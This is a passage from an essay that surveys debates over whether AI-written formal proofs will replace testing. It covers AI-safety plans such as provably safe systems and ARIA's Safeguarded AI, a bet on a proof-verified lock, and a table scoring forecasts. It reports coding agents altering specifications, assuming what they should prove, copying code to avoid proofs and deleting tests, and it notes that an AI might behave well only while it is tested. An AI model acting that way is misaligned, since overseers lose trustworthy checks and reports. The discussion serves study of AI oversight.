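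Dodds knows this, and his 2024 slides list possible uses for proofs that are easy to produce, including translating tens of millions of lines of C with guaranteed memory safety and adding proved security boundaries to old systems. In the abstract of his April lecture, *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (Dodds, 2026), the first benefit he names is eliminating whole classes of bugs "from systems at scale". He also hopes for proofs about AI systems themselves, which AI-safety proponents want most. His forecast of getting stuck is therefore best read as a claim about complete specifications, which the PDF case supports well.

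A partial specification can also require much of the code beneath it to be correct. The main theorem about xv6 concerns what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in reply. Anyone can understand that requirement, but it could fail if the kernel mishandled memory, interrupts or the disk, so the proof has to deal with all of them. The theorem also covers other commands, including some whose files must survive a power cut. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved something valuable about xv6 without describing everything a user might want from Unix.

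But a partial specification guarantees nothing about behavior it doesn't cover. Two PDF readers can both be memory-safe and still show different amounts on the same invoice. An xv6 user who runs a command outside the theorem's list knows that the kernel's internal rules still hold, but not what the command will print.

People also forget what a proof left out. When Galois verified parts of AWS-LibCrypto, an encryption library, it published a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the theorems meant. Dodds has watched such caveats disappear as results move through a client's organization. The engineers simplify them, the chief technology officer hears only the simplified results, and the public-relations team announces that the system has no bugs. When somebody finds a bug a few months later, the client calls Galois to complain.

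## Practitioners who expect testing and lighter methods to spread instead

Hillel Wayne, who has taught companies to use TLA+ for years, expects most programmers to keep working without proofs. In July 2026, the software engineering podcast The Pragmatic Engineer asked him whether AI will make formal verification mainstream. According to YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026), a third-party summary of the interview, he said that AI is making formal methods more popular, "from maybe 0.1% to 0.3%", and that even this is huge. He considers full verification overkill for most AI-written code and recommends two lighter methods: modelling a system's design without verifying the code, and property-based testing, in which a computer checks a stated property on many generated inputs.

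Wayne's reasoning is close to Dodds's, but he applies it to much smaller programs. Suppose a programmer wants to find the file with the most lines in a folder. A short script will be right 99% of the time. A specification would have to settle which characters end a line and how to handle unreadable files and links to other folders. Wayne regards getting the last 1% right as premature optimization. In his experience, thorough testing is considered enough even for nuclear plants, whose software is often cited as needing proof. He makes an exception for small, critical pieces such as cryptographic code, so he does not object to several of the targets on de Moura's list.

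### One bank transfer, three checks

The transfer function that creates money when an account pays itself is a good example for comparing the methods. The property to check is that the total in all accounts stays the same.

A generated test adds up the balances, makes a transfer with random values and adds them up again. If it picks both accounts at random from 1,000, it will try a self-transfer once in 1,000 runs on average, so 100 runs have just under a 10% chance of finding the bug. With only three accounts, about a third of runs are self-transfers, and 100 runs are practically certain to find it. The library then shrinks the failing case to a readable one, such as a $1 payment from the first account to itself. The test takes a few lines of code and runs in about a second.

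A bounded model check tries every case within set limits. With three accounts, and with balances and amounts from $0 to $5, there are 11,664 cases, including self-transfers. Model checking is more useful when operations run at the same time. Suppose an account holds $10 and two transfers of $10 to different people start at once. Each transfer reads two balances and writes two, so the eight steps can interleave in 70 orders. In 60 of them, both transfers read the $10 before either has reduced it. Both recipients get $10, the payer ends at zero, and the accounts together hold $10 too much. A test that makes one transfer at a time can't find this bug. Wayne said that bugs of this kind, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts, keep coming back in distributed systems.

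A proof covers any number of accounts, and it fails until someone fixes the self-transfer. It also reveals a problem that the small world doesn't show. The C code stores balances as 32-bit integers, which can hold at most $21,474,836.47 if the bank counts in cents. The checker rejects the proof until someone rules out larger balances or changes the type.

| | Generated test | Bounded model check | Proof |
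|---|---|---|---|
| What success establishes | The total stayed the same for the inputs tried | It stays the same in every case within the limits | It stays the same for all inputs that meet the stated assumptions |
| Payment to oneself | Probably finds it, given few accounts | Finds it | Finds it |
| Two transfers at once | Misses it unless the test runs them together, and often even then | Finds it if the model includes the separate steps | Finds it only if the specification covers simultaneous transfers |
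| Balance too large | Finds it if the generator tries huge values | Misses it | Finds it |
| What somebody has to supply | Property, generator | Property, model of the design | Property, assumptions, formal model of the code, proof |

The property is the same in all three columns. If a language model writes the proof for a function like this one, most of the reason to stop at testing disappears. Wayne's argument therefore has to depend on the other entries in the bottom row, especially who comes up with the property.

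### Properties that cannot fail

In a March 2026 newsletter post, *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne looks at the specifications beginners get from AI. He reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude". One project he examined also had a specification in Alloy, a related language. Its rule is that a computer may import a file if the policy allows unsigned files or the file is signed. It then checks that a computer may import a signed file, which is true by definition. The specification didn't compile, so presumably nobody had run it.

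Wayne finds that the properties in almost every AI-written specification catch slips such as a forgotten update but miss failures that depend on timing or on steps far apart, which are the reason to use formal methods. Experts get more out of the same AI models. Cheng Huang of Microsoft, for instance, got one to write a much subtler property about stale reads. Wayne wonders whether AI reduces the practice a beginner needs from 80 hours to 20 or only to 75. At Demirbas's workshop at MongoDB, almost everyone was writing formal models after less than two hours of instruction. This suggests a large reduction, though starting a model is easier than finding a property that might fail.

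Wayne added that his post might be "laughably obsolete by June". In July he repeated the complaint, but he was still relying on his tests from March, and stronger models have come out since.

### Hatfield-Dodds and the agent that writes tests

A property-based testing experiment had already shown that AI can find useful properties. One of its authors was Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and helps maintain Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python. A year earlier, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk he gave in a personal capacity, had criticized three hopes that people attach to proof:

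1. Some people hope to verify AI models themselves. Even a small model has billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact ones makes the problem simpler but the conclusions irrelevant.
2. Others hope to prove that an AI's actions are safe in the world. They would first have to show that their mathematical description of the world is accurate, so they have only moved the problem. He estimated that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.
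3. A third group wants AI to build verified software in place of generally capable AI. He expects such software to lose to machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He also thinks it takes only a simple loop to turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that takes them.

The title makes the talk sound more hostile to software verification than it was. Hatfield-Dodds said he was "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software. That work has since gone well, including at his employer. This progress doesn't address his first two objections, because the new proofs are about ordinary code, not neural networks or microbiology.

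In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude read 100 Python packages, work out what the code was supposed to do, and write and run property tests. It produced 984 bug reports for $5,474. The researchers set aside the lowest-scoring fifth, checked a random sample of 50 of the remaining reports and judged 56% of them valid, or about $10 per valid report. One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. In one false alarm, Claude reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendars.

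A bad property does less harm in property testing than in a proof. If Claude misunderstands Easter when writing a test, someone wastes a few minutes on a false report. But if it proves a property that is true by definition, people may trust code that nobody has really checked. For this reason, Keefer (2026), in *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, calls AI-written property tests "almost pure upside". That slightly overstates the case, because a weak property that passes can also give false confidence, though people seldom claim that a test suite proves code correct.

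### Tests run on the real program

Testing has another advantage even if proofs become easy to produce, because it needs no mathematical model of the program's surroundings. Eleven months before he declared formal verification mainstream, Keles wrote an essay in defence of testing that used speed as an example. Proving that one version of a program is faster than another on a particular chip would require a formal model of the chip's caches and its predictions about what to compute next, while a tester can just run both versions. He also pointed out that even people who want proofs need tests, because a counterexample shows that a theorem is false and a failed proof attempt doesn't.

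Keles favours combining proof with testing. A team proves properties of a simple, slow version of a program, then runs both it and the fast version that customers use on the same random inputs and compares the results. AWS did this with Cedar, its language for access policies. Kim (2026) described a similar need for testing in a keynote about an authorization system. The system's core logic had already been verified, but the proof relied on assumptions about the systems around it, so her team worked on generating test inputs.

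Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, including Dodds, measured how hard it is to get from a test to a proof in *FVSpec* (2026). They collected 7,413 property tests from public Python projects and had AI agents translate them into Lean theorems, which worked for 35%. Three leading models then settled an average of 70% of the easier theorems in a sample and 49% of the harder ones. At those rates, very roughly a fifth of the original tests would end in a settled theorem. Even then, the theorem would be about a Lean version of the code, whereas the original tests ran on the Python itself. In 41% of the translated samples, the Lean version was only a placeholder. Newer models would surely do better at the proofs, but databases, clocks and networks will still be hard to describe in Lean.

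Arnaud Spiwack, the Tweag engineer who wrote only specifications and left the code to a model, chose a small solver for logical formulas because it is easy to specify. Even so, the main invariant was about 50 lines long, and he got it wrong at first (Spiwack 2026, *Are we formal proofs yet?*). He guesses that the proofs used about 100 times as much AI as the code did. The work went considerably faster than writing the code and proofs by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program himself without a proof, which is the alternative that proofs compete with for most software.

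### What tests miss

After 25 years of telling people it had no interest in formal methods, the trading firm Jane Street announced in June 2026 that it was building a team for them. It already uses property-based tests and has invested heavily in testing tools, but it now argues that "tests aren't enough" because they can't cover all the states a program may reach. Its evidence comes from type systems, which can rule out a whole class of bugs, such as two threads changing the same data at once. Its programmers found that AI agents benefit a great deal from such guarantees. The firm hopes to make formal methods as widely useful as its type system is today, though it says models still need human guidance with complex proofs.

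Agents can also overfit to tests. If a test fails when account 7 pays itself, an agent can add a special case for account 7. Random inputs make this harder, and a special case doesn't help if the agent must prove the code correct for all accounts.

But an agent can cheat on a proof. Spiwack's agent altered his specification, assumed facts it was supposed to prove, and once copied the whole program to avoid proving that a change to it was correct. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, said in Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026) that coding agents given a hard enough task eventually delete the tests. He suspects that stricter checks, including formal verification, make this behaviour worse. Spiwack's remedy is to keep the few statements that matter in a separate place, where a person will notice any change. That would catch an altered specification,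 but it wouldn't stop an agent from making the code slow or convoluted to complete a proof.

The cost comparison is changing quickly. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) reports proofs for more than half of the test requirements in real server software, at an average of $2.19 per API (a set of operations that other programs can call). The paper says this is cheaper than manual testing, but AI has made testing cheaper too. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents have since written a verified garbage collector (the part of a language's runtime that reclaims unused memory) with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person directing agents through 2,087 sets of changes in 37 days, during which no incorrect proof entered the record. It argues that one person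 can manage so much fallible output only because nobody has to review the proofs. On this view, verification saves labour, at least for projects that need proofs anyway.

There may also be a market for something between a test and a proof. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) conjectures that an AI could be invaluable even without full proofs if its verdicts on programs were right 99.99% of the time and each came with a checkable explanation. Most companies would gladly accept one wrong verdict in 10,000, but the makers of a cryptographic library probably shouldn't.

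### What programmers use now

Property-based testing is much more widely used than proof, but it isn't mainstream either. *Properties for the People* (Pierce, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than 5% of Python users said they used Hypothesis. Wilson estimates that, to a first approximation, 0% of people use such techniques. Pierce wants programmers to direct AI agents by writing properties, but he says the main obstacle is that properties can be hard to write. He doesn't want AIs to write specifications "all by themselves". The lighter methods therefore share the problem that Dodds thinks will stop proofs, although a tester can begin with one easy property and add others later.

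AWS's programming tool Kiro is a sign that testing reaches ordinary developers before formal verification does. Cook cites Kiro as a reason specification is becoming mainstream. But Kiro's documentation describes generating hundreds of tests from a requirement, such as that a car added to a user's favourites must appear in their list, and states that this is "not formal verification".

People on this side have commercial interests too. Antithesis sponsored the podcast episode with Wayne, who was about to start work there. *New Logic for Programmers (and the future of this newsletter)* describes his job as making property-based testing and related tools "understandable to everyday engineers". Keefer's talk was for Antithesis, which has also hired the creator of Hypothesis and Liam DeVoe, who co-wrote the Python experiment. Jane Street is both a customer of Antithesis and an investor in it,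 which makes its decision to hire a proof team more telling. Wayne preferred lighter methods before he took the job. In 2019, he wrote that getting a specification from 95% to 99% correct takes much more work than getting it from 85% to 95%, and that he was staying where the returns were highest.

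## What AI-safety proponents expect from cheap proofs

A specification that is 95% right may be enough for Wayne, but not for people who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, because a hostile and very capable AI would look for the cases the specification missed. Some of these people want proofs to govern chips, laboratories and drones as well as programs, and they want this within years.

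### Machines that demand a proof

The boldest plan is in *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, the physicist involved in Signal Shot, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The paper extends Kleppmann's argument about unreliable language models to a malicious superintelligence. Even such a system could write the proofs, because no amount of intelligence would let it prove something false. The proof checker can be tiny, and one for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines of Python. But the bugs that AI agents found in Lean's kernel in August 2026 show that a checker gives this protection only if its own code is correct.

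AI-safety proponents want to enforce rules through "provable contracts", which are built into secure hardware that checks for compliance before it lets a device act. Software would carry its own proof, an idea that George Necula proposed in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. The chips that run AI would refuse any program whose proof didn't meet their rules. Other contracts would control how people can change the rules, for example by a vote.

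Under this plan, terrorists who wanted to have an AI design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones would have to defeat several barriers. The AI would not produce a design without a proof that the design was safe for humans. Chips would not run an uncertified AI, and factories would not sell chips that lacked this check. The DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a separate proof before they would operate.

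Tegmark and Omohundro want to secure nuclear weapons and high-risk biology laboratories first, then the supply of AI chips. They would have people write the specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. In 2023, they thought the hard steps were writing the code and the proof, which is nearly the reverse of what Dodds expects. One of their examples of an easy specification is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even this one needs more thought, because someone with a stolen password has valid credentials.

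### World model, specification, verifier

In May 2024, 17 authors put this plan into a wider family of proposals. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification, given the world model

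In simplified notation, the verifier has to establish that

P(the system violates *S*, according to *M*) ≤ *ε*

where *S* is the specification, *M* the world model and *ε* the risk that society accepts. An absolute proof is the case *ε* = 0. Where nobody can find a proof, the definition also allows an estimated bound that improves with more computing power.

The reactor function shows what the world model adds. Its contract requires only that the result be false at 2200 degrees or more. A safety specification might require that the reactor itself never reach 2500 degrees. To prove that, somebody has to describe the reactor. Say that the sensor is off by at most 20 degrees, the software checks it once a second, the temperature rises by at most 30 degrees a second, and shutdown takes at most five seconds. Then:

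1. If a reading is below 2200, the real temperature is below 2220.
2. At the next check, one second later, it is below 2250.
3. If that check triggers the shutdown, the temperature stays below 2250 + 5 × 30 = 2400.

The reactor is therefore safe with 100 degrees to spare, as long as those four figures are right. If a coolant leak lets the temperature rise by 60 degrees a second, the same sum gives 2580 degrees, and the proof, though still valid, no longer applies to this reactor.

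Probabilities depend on the world model in the same way. If two sensors each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, Dalrymple and colleagues would put the chance of both failing at one in a million, provided the failures are independent. They are not independent if a single fire can burn through both sensors' cables.

They argue that testing can't replace such a model. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, we can estimate that it fails less than once in a million miles, though 95% confidence would require about three million miles without trouble. But the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. An AI might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. They cite bridges as an example of what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the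 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate is now below 0.4% per decade.

### Extracting code from neural networks

None of this requires a proof about the inside of a neural network, the table of learned numbers behind a modern AI model. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the powerful programs people deploy would not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Omohundro would let a network write a program for a dangerous job only if it also supplied a proof that the program was safe.

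Tegmark has since made this the centre of his proposal. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggested using the most powerful networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having them write what they learned as verified code. He compared this to asking a brilliant scientist, who has worked out how to fly a rocket to a space station, to program the method instead of steering the rocket. In the writing step, which he calls "vericoding", a person supplies the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. At the time, AI could do this for 82% of his group's test problems in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and he expected these rates to rise soon.

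The plan works only if a network can put its skills into code. Tegmark points out that cats can't program, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectures, without offering any measurement, that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a near-superintelligent AI would be good at putting its skills into code.

Even if he is right, some skills have no specification to be verified against. Physics can supply one for docking a rocket, but no formula defines a tumour on an X-ray, so it is unclear what one would prove about a program that finds tumours. Hatfield-Dodds expects verified tools to lose to machine learning because machine learning is most useful for tasks like this. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong thought demanding a proof for every dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

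### Why they want more, and sooner

If Kleppmann's forecast comes true five years late, software will have more bugs in the meantime. A delay matters more to the safety proponents, who want proofs in place before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at almost everything. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of 2027 or 2032 for AGI, depending on the definition, and expected superintelligence a few years later. Tegmark and Omohundro think malicious AGIs would very likely find the weaknesses in any system without a safety proof. Testing offers little protection against an opponent who looks for untested cases, and a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to fix the bug.

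In Kleppmann's inequality, S + P + U < B, the risk of extinction makes the benefit, B, so large that almost any spending on specifications and proofs is worthwhile. But spending more helps only if somebody knows what to specify, and a safe world is even harder to define than the web browser in Dodds's example.

Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, who worked at the safety organization FAR AI, set out a timetable in August 2024. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, combined forecasts about AI in general with their own hopes for proof:

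| Date | What they expected or hoped for |
|---|---|
| 2025 | In a hopeful scenario, researchers adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to write verified software and hardware |
| About 2026 | AI proves theorems as well as people with PhDs, and may turn a specification for an industrial controller into a verified program "in an afternoon" |
| 2027 | Human-level AI is likely, according to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner |
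| 2028–2029 | Superhuman AI follows, on the same forecast |
| By 2030 | There is a significant chance of AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

In the hopeful scenario, organizations feed their old code to the adapted model and get formally verified replacements, and the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". The predicted date for theorem proving was nearly right, but the scenario did not come true.

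Goldhaber and Omohundro expected tools to improve so fast that they advised people to prepare for better ones rather than start big projects with the tools of 2024. About half of their 14 suggested projects concern specifications or formal models, such as a library of reusable safety specifications or a formal model of mechanical engineering. So, like Dodds, they expected a lot of this work to remain once proofs were easy to produce, but they were much more hopeful than Dodds that people could do it.

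A reader estimated that the whole plan would take a Manhattan Project lasting five to ten years, and worried about getting programmers to adopt verification. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work and that programmers didn't need to learn verification, only to realize that it mattered and ask for it. Like Fisher, he doubted that people would act before things got much worse, and he suspected that disasters caused by AI would be needed to make them act.

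### Can anyone model enough of the world?

That same month, Andrew Dickson (2024) replied to both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he objects on the basis of everything else that a guarantee about the world requires.

Engineers used a verification tool on the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander. The verification did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

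Living things are harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

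Even if the modelling succeeds, a buyer with a flawless proof about a DNA synthesizer may not know whether the machine on the bench matches the one described in the proof, because someone may have swapped a chip or made a mistake in the factory. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the hardware it runs on at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

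He also expected that AI wouldn't help much with modelling until it was superintelligent, when it would be too late. The AI-written proofs of 2026 don't settle this. They show that AI can prove difficult things about programs and mathematics, which already have exact definitions, but he doubted that biology and physics could be defined well enough.

A commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, arguing that nobody has to simulate a human body to build a synthesizer that can't make certain known pathogens. For example, the machine could store a list of dangerous sequences and refuse any order that shares a stretch of 50 DNA letters with one of them. That is an exact property of a program, and somebody could prove it today. But the proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen, or a customer who orders pieces of 49 letters and joins them at home. Both sides have a point, because the guarantee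 is feasible but much narrower than a proof that the machine's products are safe.

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew different conclusions. He wrote that people can design new systems whose safety is provable, rather than having to verify existing ones. He added that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on those laws.

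In the discussion with Goldhaber, he also stressed that a proof needs only limits on what a system can do, not an exact simulation. The reactor proof, for example, used a maximum rate of heating and left out the physics of the core. But limits can become too loose to be useful. Omohundro's own example is *x* − *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two *x*'s separately finds only that it lies between −1 and 1. Better methods keep track of how such terms are related, but the calculations can grow enormously, and critics doubt that these methods will ever work for large neural networks.

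Adversaries make physical systems harder to model. Engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but Omohundro concedes that an attacker could tamper with the beams during manufacture so that the models no longer apply. His answer is to model the attack too, which means the model must also cover the steelworks and whatever the steelworks depends on.

His reply is most convincing for things that people build, because engineers can simplify a lock, a chip or a reactor until its behaviour is easy to prove. They can't redesign the human immune system or the voters whom a chatbot might mislead, and some of the worst dangers on Tegmark and Omohundro's list involve one or the other.

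### A bet on a lock

One of the 14 projects was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds called it a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail. He had turned down an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He supported the research as one approach among several but thought the paper was uncritical about formal verification. As an exercise, he suggested writing a specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on altering wild species and on preventing pandemics.

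Goldhaber took the bet, staking $1,000 against $10,000. Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, with a proof that it can't be mechanically picked, and at least three matching locks have been made.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. They may study the design first. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
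- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys that are all secure.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no expert makes a credible attempt, each gives half of his stake to charity.
- A member of the LessWrong team settles disputes, probably by following the majority view of his colleagues.

They left the definition of "picking" open. One commenter thought they should discuss the definition in advance, while another replied that finding a good one was a large part of the challenge. Another reader asked about an electronic key that can change shape. If a lock has only 1,000 possible keys and the device tries one every five seconds, it opens the lock within 84 minutes without exploiting any flaw in the mechanism. A proof could rule this out only if the specification limited the number of attempts, or if the lock had far more possible keys.

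At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even with about a 9% chance of winning, so he didn't need much confidence to take the bet. He later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical devices to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up.

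By early December 2026, no verified lock seems to have appeared. The closest thing is a lock by the engineer Shane Wighton, which *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) described in April. Turning the key moves the whole inner mechanism out of reach, so someone with a tool in the keyhole can't find the right combination by feel. Omohundro had recommended much the same principle, separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. But Vedhathiri mentions no formal proof, and without one the lock doesn't count. Unless a proof and three locks appear in the next few weeks, Hatfield-Dodds will win.

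His win would be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, since it seems nobody seriously tried to build one. It would be better evidence about demand, because no team built one during two years of rapid improvement in provers, even though a lock is far simpler than a laboratory and burglars give people a reason to want a good one.

### How Britain's programme changed its aim

The largest practical test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed and directed it. In early 2024, he planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical safety guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI act only if its plan came with a valid proof. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would help build a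 consensus for using powerful AI only in this way.

The programme had three parts: tools for writing world models and checking proofs, AI specially trained to use those tools, and applications. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the main AI work for 2026 and 2027, but it never started. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to fund. Shortly before the application deadline, he told a colleague that he would probably not select any team. The colleague asked why they didn't stop, and they did.

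ARIA then dropped the next round of applications that involved physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper is less useful if people can get the same AI without one. Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

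*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann moved the £18 million meant for training AI to the tools that groups of AI agents will use to write and check proofs. Applications now start with cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's favourite early candidate was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Later in 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed open funding for teams building verified security software.

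Because of the deadline, safety proponents asked for more than practitioners did in 2023. As it came closer, the directors of this ARIA programme reduced its aims, because they thought software could have an effect sooner than power grids could. One of ARIA's research teams is still working on certifying how AI agents behave in the world, and Ammann wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But ARIA stopped the physical demonstrations before they could show whether the world models were good enough.

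For one of the completed plans, on modeling drug supply chains, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before it could choose the most promising uses. A prover can't do those interviews, although AI might help turn the answers into mathematics.

Ammann also treats one of Dickson's objections as an open problem. Before acting on a company's proof, a regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. Ammann hopes to adapt methods from cryptography and supply-chain security to solve this problem.

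### One field or two?

Safety proponents and verification practitioners overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who develops SMT solvers, signed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as did Sanjit Seshia, Alessandro Abate and Jeannette Wing, who have all researched formal methods. The proposal is therefore hard to dismiss as the work of people who have never tried to verify anything. Their support doesn't settle whether it will work, though, and Dickson supports his objections with a paper Seshia co-wrote on the difficulties of verifying AI.

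Mike Dodds belongs to both camps too. He and Evan Miyazono, founder of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for using formal methods to control untrusted AI, for example by requiring a proof with any code it writes. Supporters admit that an AI might attack the checker, or write code that satisfies the specification but does harm nobody thought to forbid. Many now describe proof as one of several layers of protection, which is close to what Hatfield-Dodds wanted.

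Byron Cook's rules for agents are a simple version of a gatekeeper, but AWS's software does not model what happens after it allows an action. For example, an agent could send money to an allowed country, and someone there could forward it to a forbidden one.

The remaining disagreement is about how far a proof can reach. For a DNA synthesizer, three increasingly ambitious claims might be:

| Claim | What somebody has to model |
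|---|---|
| The screening program refuses every order that matches its list | The program and the processor that runs it |
| The machine never makes a listed sequence, even if someone tampers with it | Also the valves, the chemistry, the casing and the attacker's tools |
| Nothing the machine makes will hurt anyone | Also human biology, and what customers do with the DNA |

Kleppmann, de Moura and Cook's forecasts are about software, so they apply to the claim about the screening program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove at least the claim about tampering, and their virus example requires proving the claim about harm. Proving either of those two claims would also require AI to help build and test models of the physical world. Proofs about code give little indication of how soon AI could do that. Ammann now expects some of these models to need a different standard. For subjects such as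 epidemics and the climate, she suggests checking that a model is consistent, because it may be impossible to prove the model correct.

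## How soon models can write the proofs without experts

People who disagree about specifications and models of the physical world mostly agree that AI will write proofs about code. They differ on when, and some of the dates they predicted have passed. The earliest forecasts came from people working on AI safety. In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers estimated AI was about two years away from proving theorems as well as people with PhDs.

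Practitioners made their forecasts later and mostly gave no date. One exception is Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions*, who expect AI to be able to formalize the standard theory of a realistic programming language within a year. In early December 2026, the forecasts stood as follows:

| Who | When | Forecast | Due | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
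| Goldhaber and Omohundro | August 2024 | AI proves theorems as well as people with PhDs | About August 2026 | Right |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro | August 2024 | AI may turn a specification into a verified industrial controller "in an afternoon" | About August 2026 | Plausible for small programs, not for large systems |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro | August 2024 | In a hopeful scenario, AI replaces the world's insecure software | From 2025 | Did not happen |
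| Hatfield-Dodds | 2024 | Nobody makes a lock with a proof that it can't be picked | End of 2026 | Very probably right |
| Dodds | September 2025 | Theorem proving becomes "cheap, abundant, and automatic" | No date | Too vague to score, but moving that way |
| Tegmark | November 2025 | AI gets better at writing verified programs | Soon | Right |
| Kleppmann | December 2025 | Proof writing becomes fully automatic | "In the next few years" | Not due yet |
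| Kleppmann | December 2025 | Verification becomes mainstream | "In the foreseeable future" | Too vague to score |
| Byron Cook | December 2025 | GPT-6 and Gemini 4 are basically superhuman at writing secure code on the first try | Release of both models | Both are out, but the claim is untested |
| Byron Cook | February 2026 | Coding agents and proof "completely change how code is written" | No clear date | Too vague to score |
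| De Moura | February 2026 | People rebuild the critical software stack with proofs | No date | Too vague to score |
| De Moura | 2026 | People stop writing Lean because AI writes it | No date | Too vague to score |
| Nowacki and colleagues | 2026 | AI formalizes the standard theory of realistic programming languages | 2027 | Not due yet |

Byron Cook's "yes" answered the Cognitive Revolution host's question about whether that was "where we're headed". Both models now exist, but a fair test would compare their first attempts with those of good programmers, and nobody seems to have published one. The proof results of 2026 can't replace that test, because they come from loops in which a model may fail many times before it succeeds. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a small reason for doubt. While verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain, the company found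 bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. But Opus 4.8 is a different model from those two, and finding bugs is a different job from avoiding them.

### A month on Move

Ilya Sergey's proof about Move, a language for programs that handle money on blockchains, shows in unusual detail what an expert still had to do in early 2026. Move has a borrow checker, which rejects programs that might use a reference (the address of some data) after the data is gone. Suppose a record `p` has a part `x`, which has a part `f`. The reference `w` points to `p.x.f`, and `u` points to `p.x`. If the program overwrites everything at `u`, the data that `w` points to may disappear.

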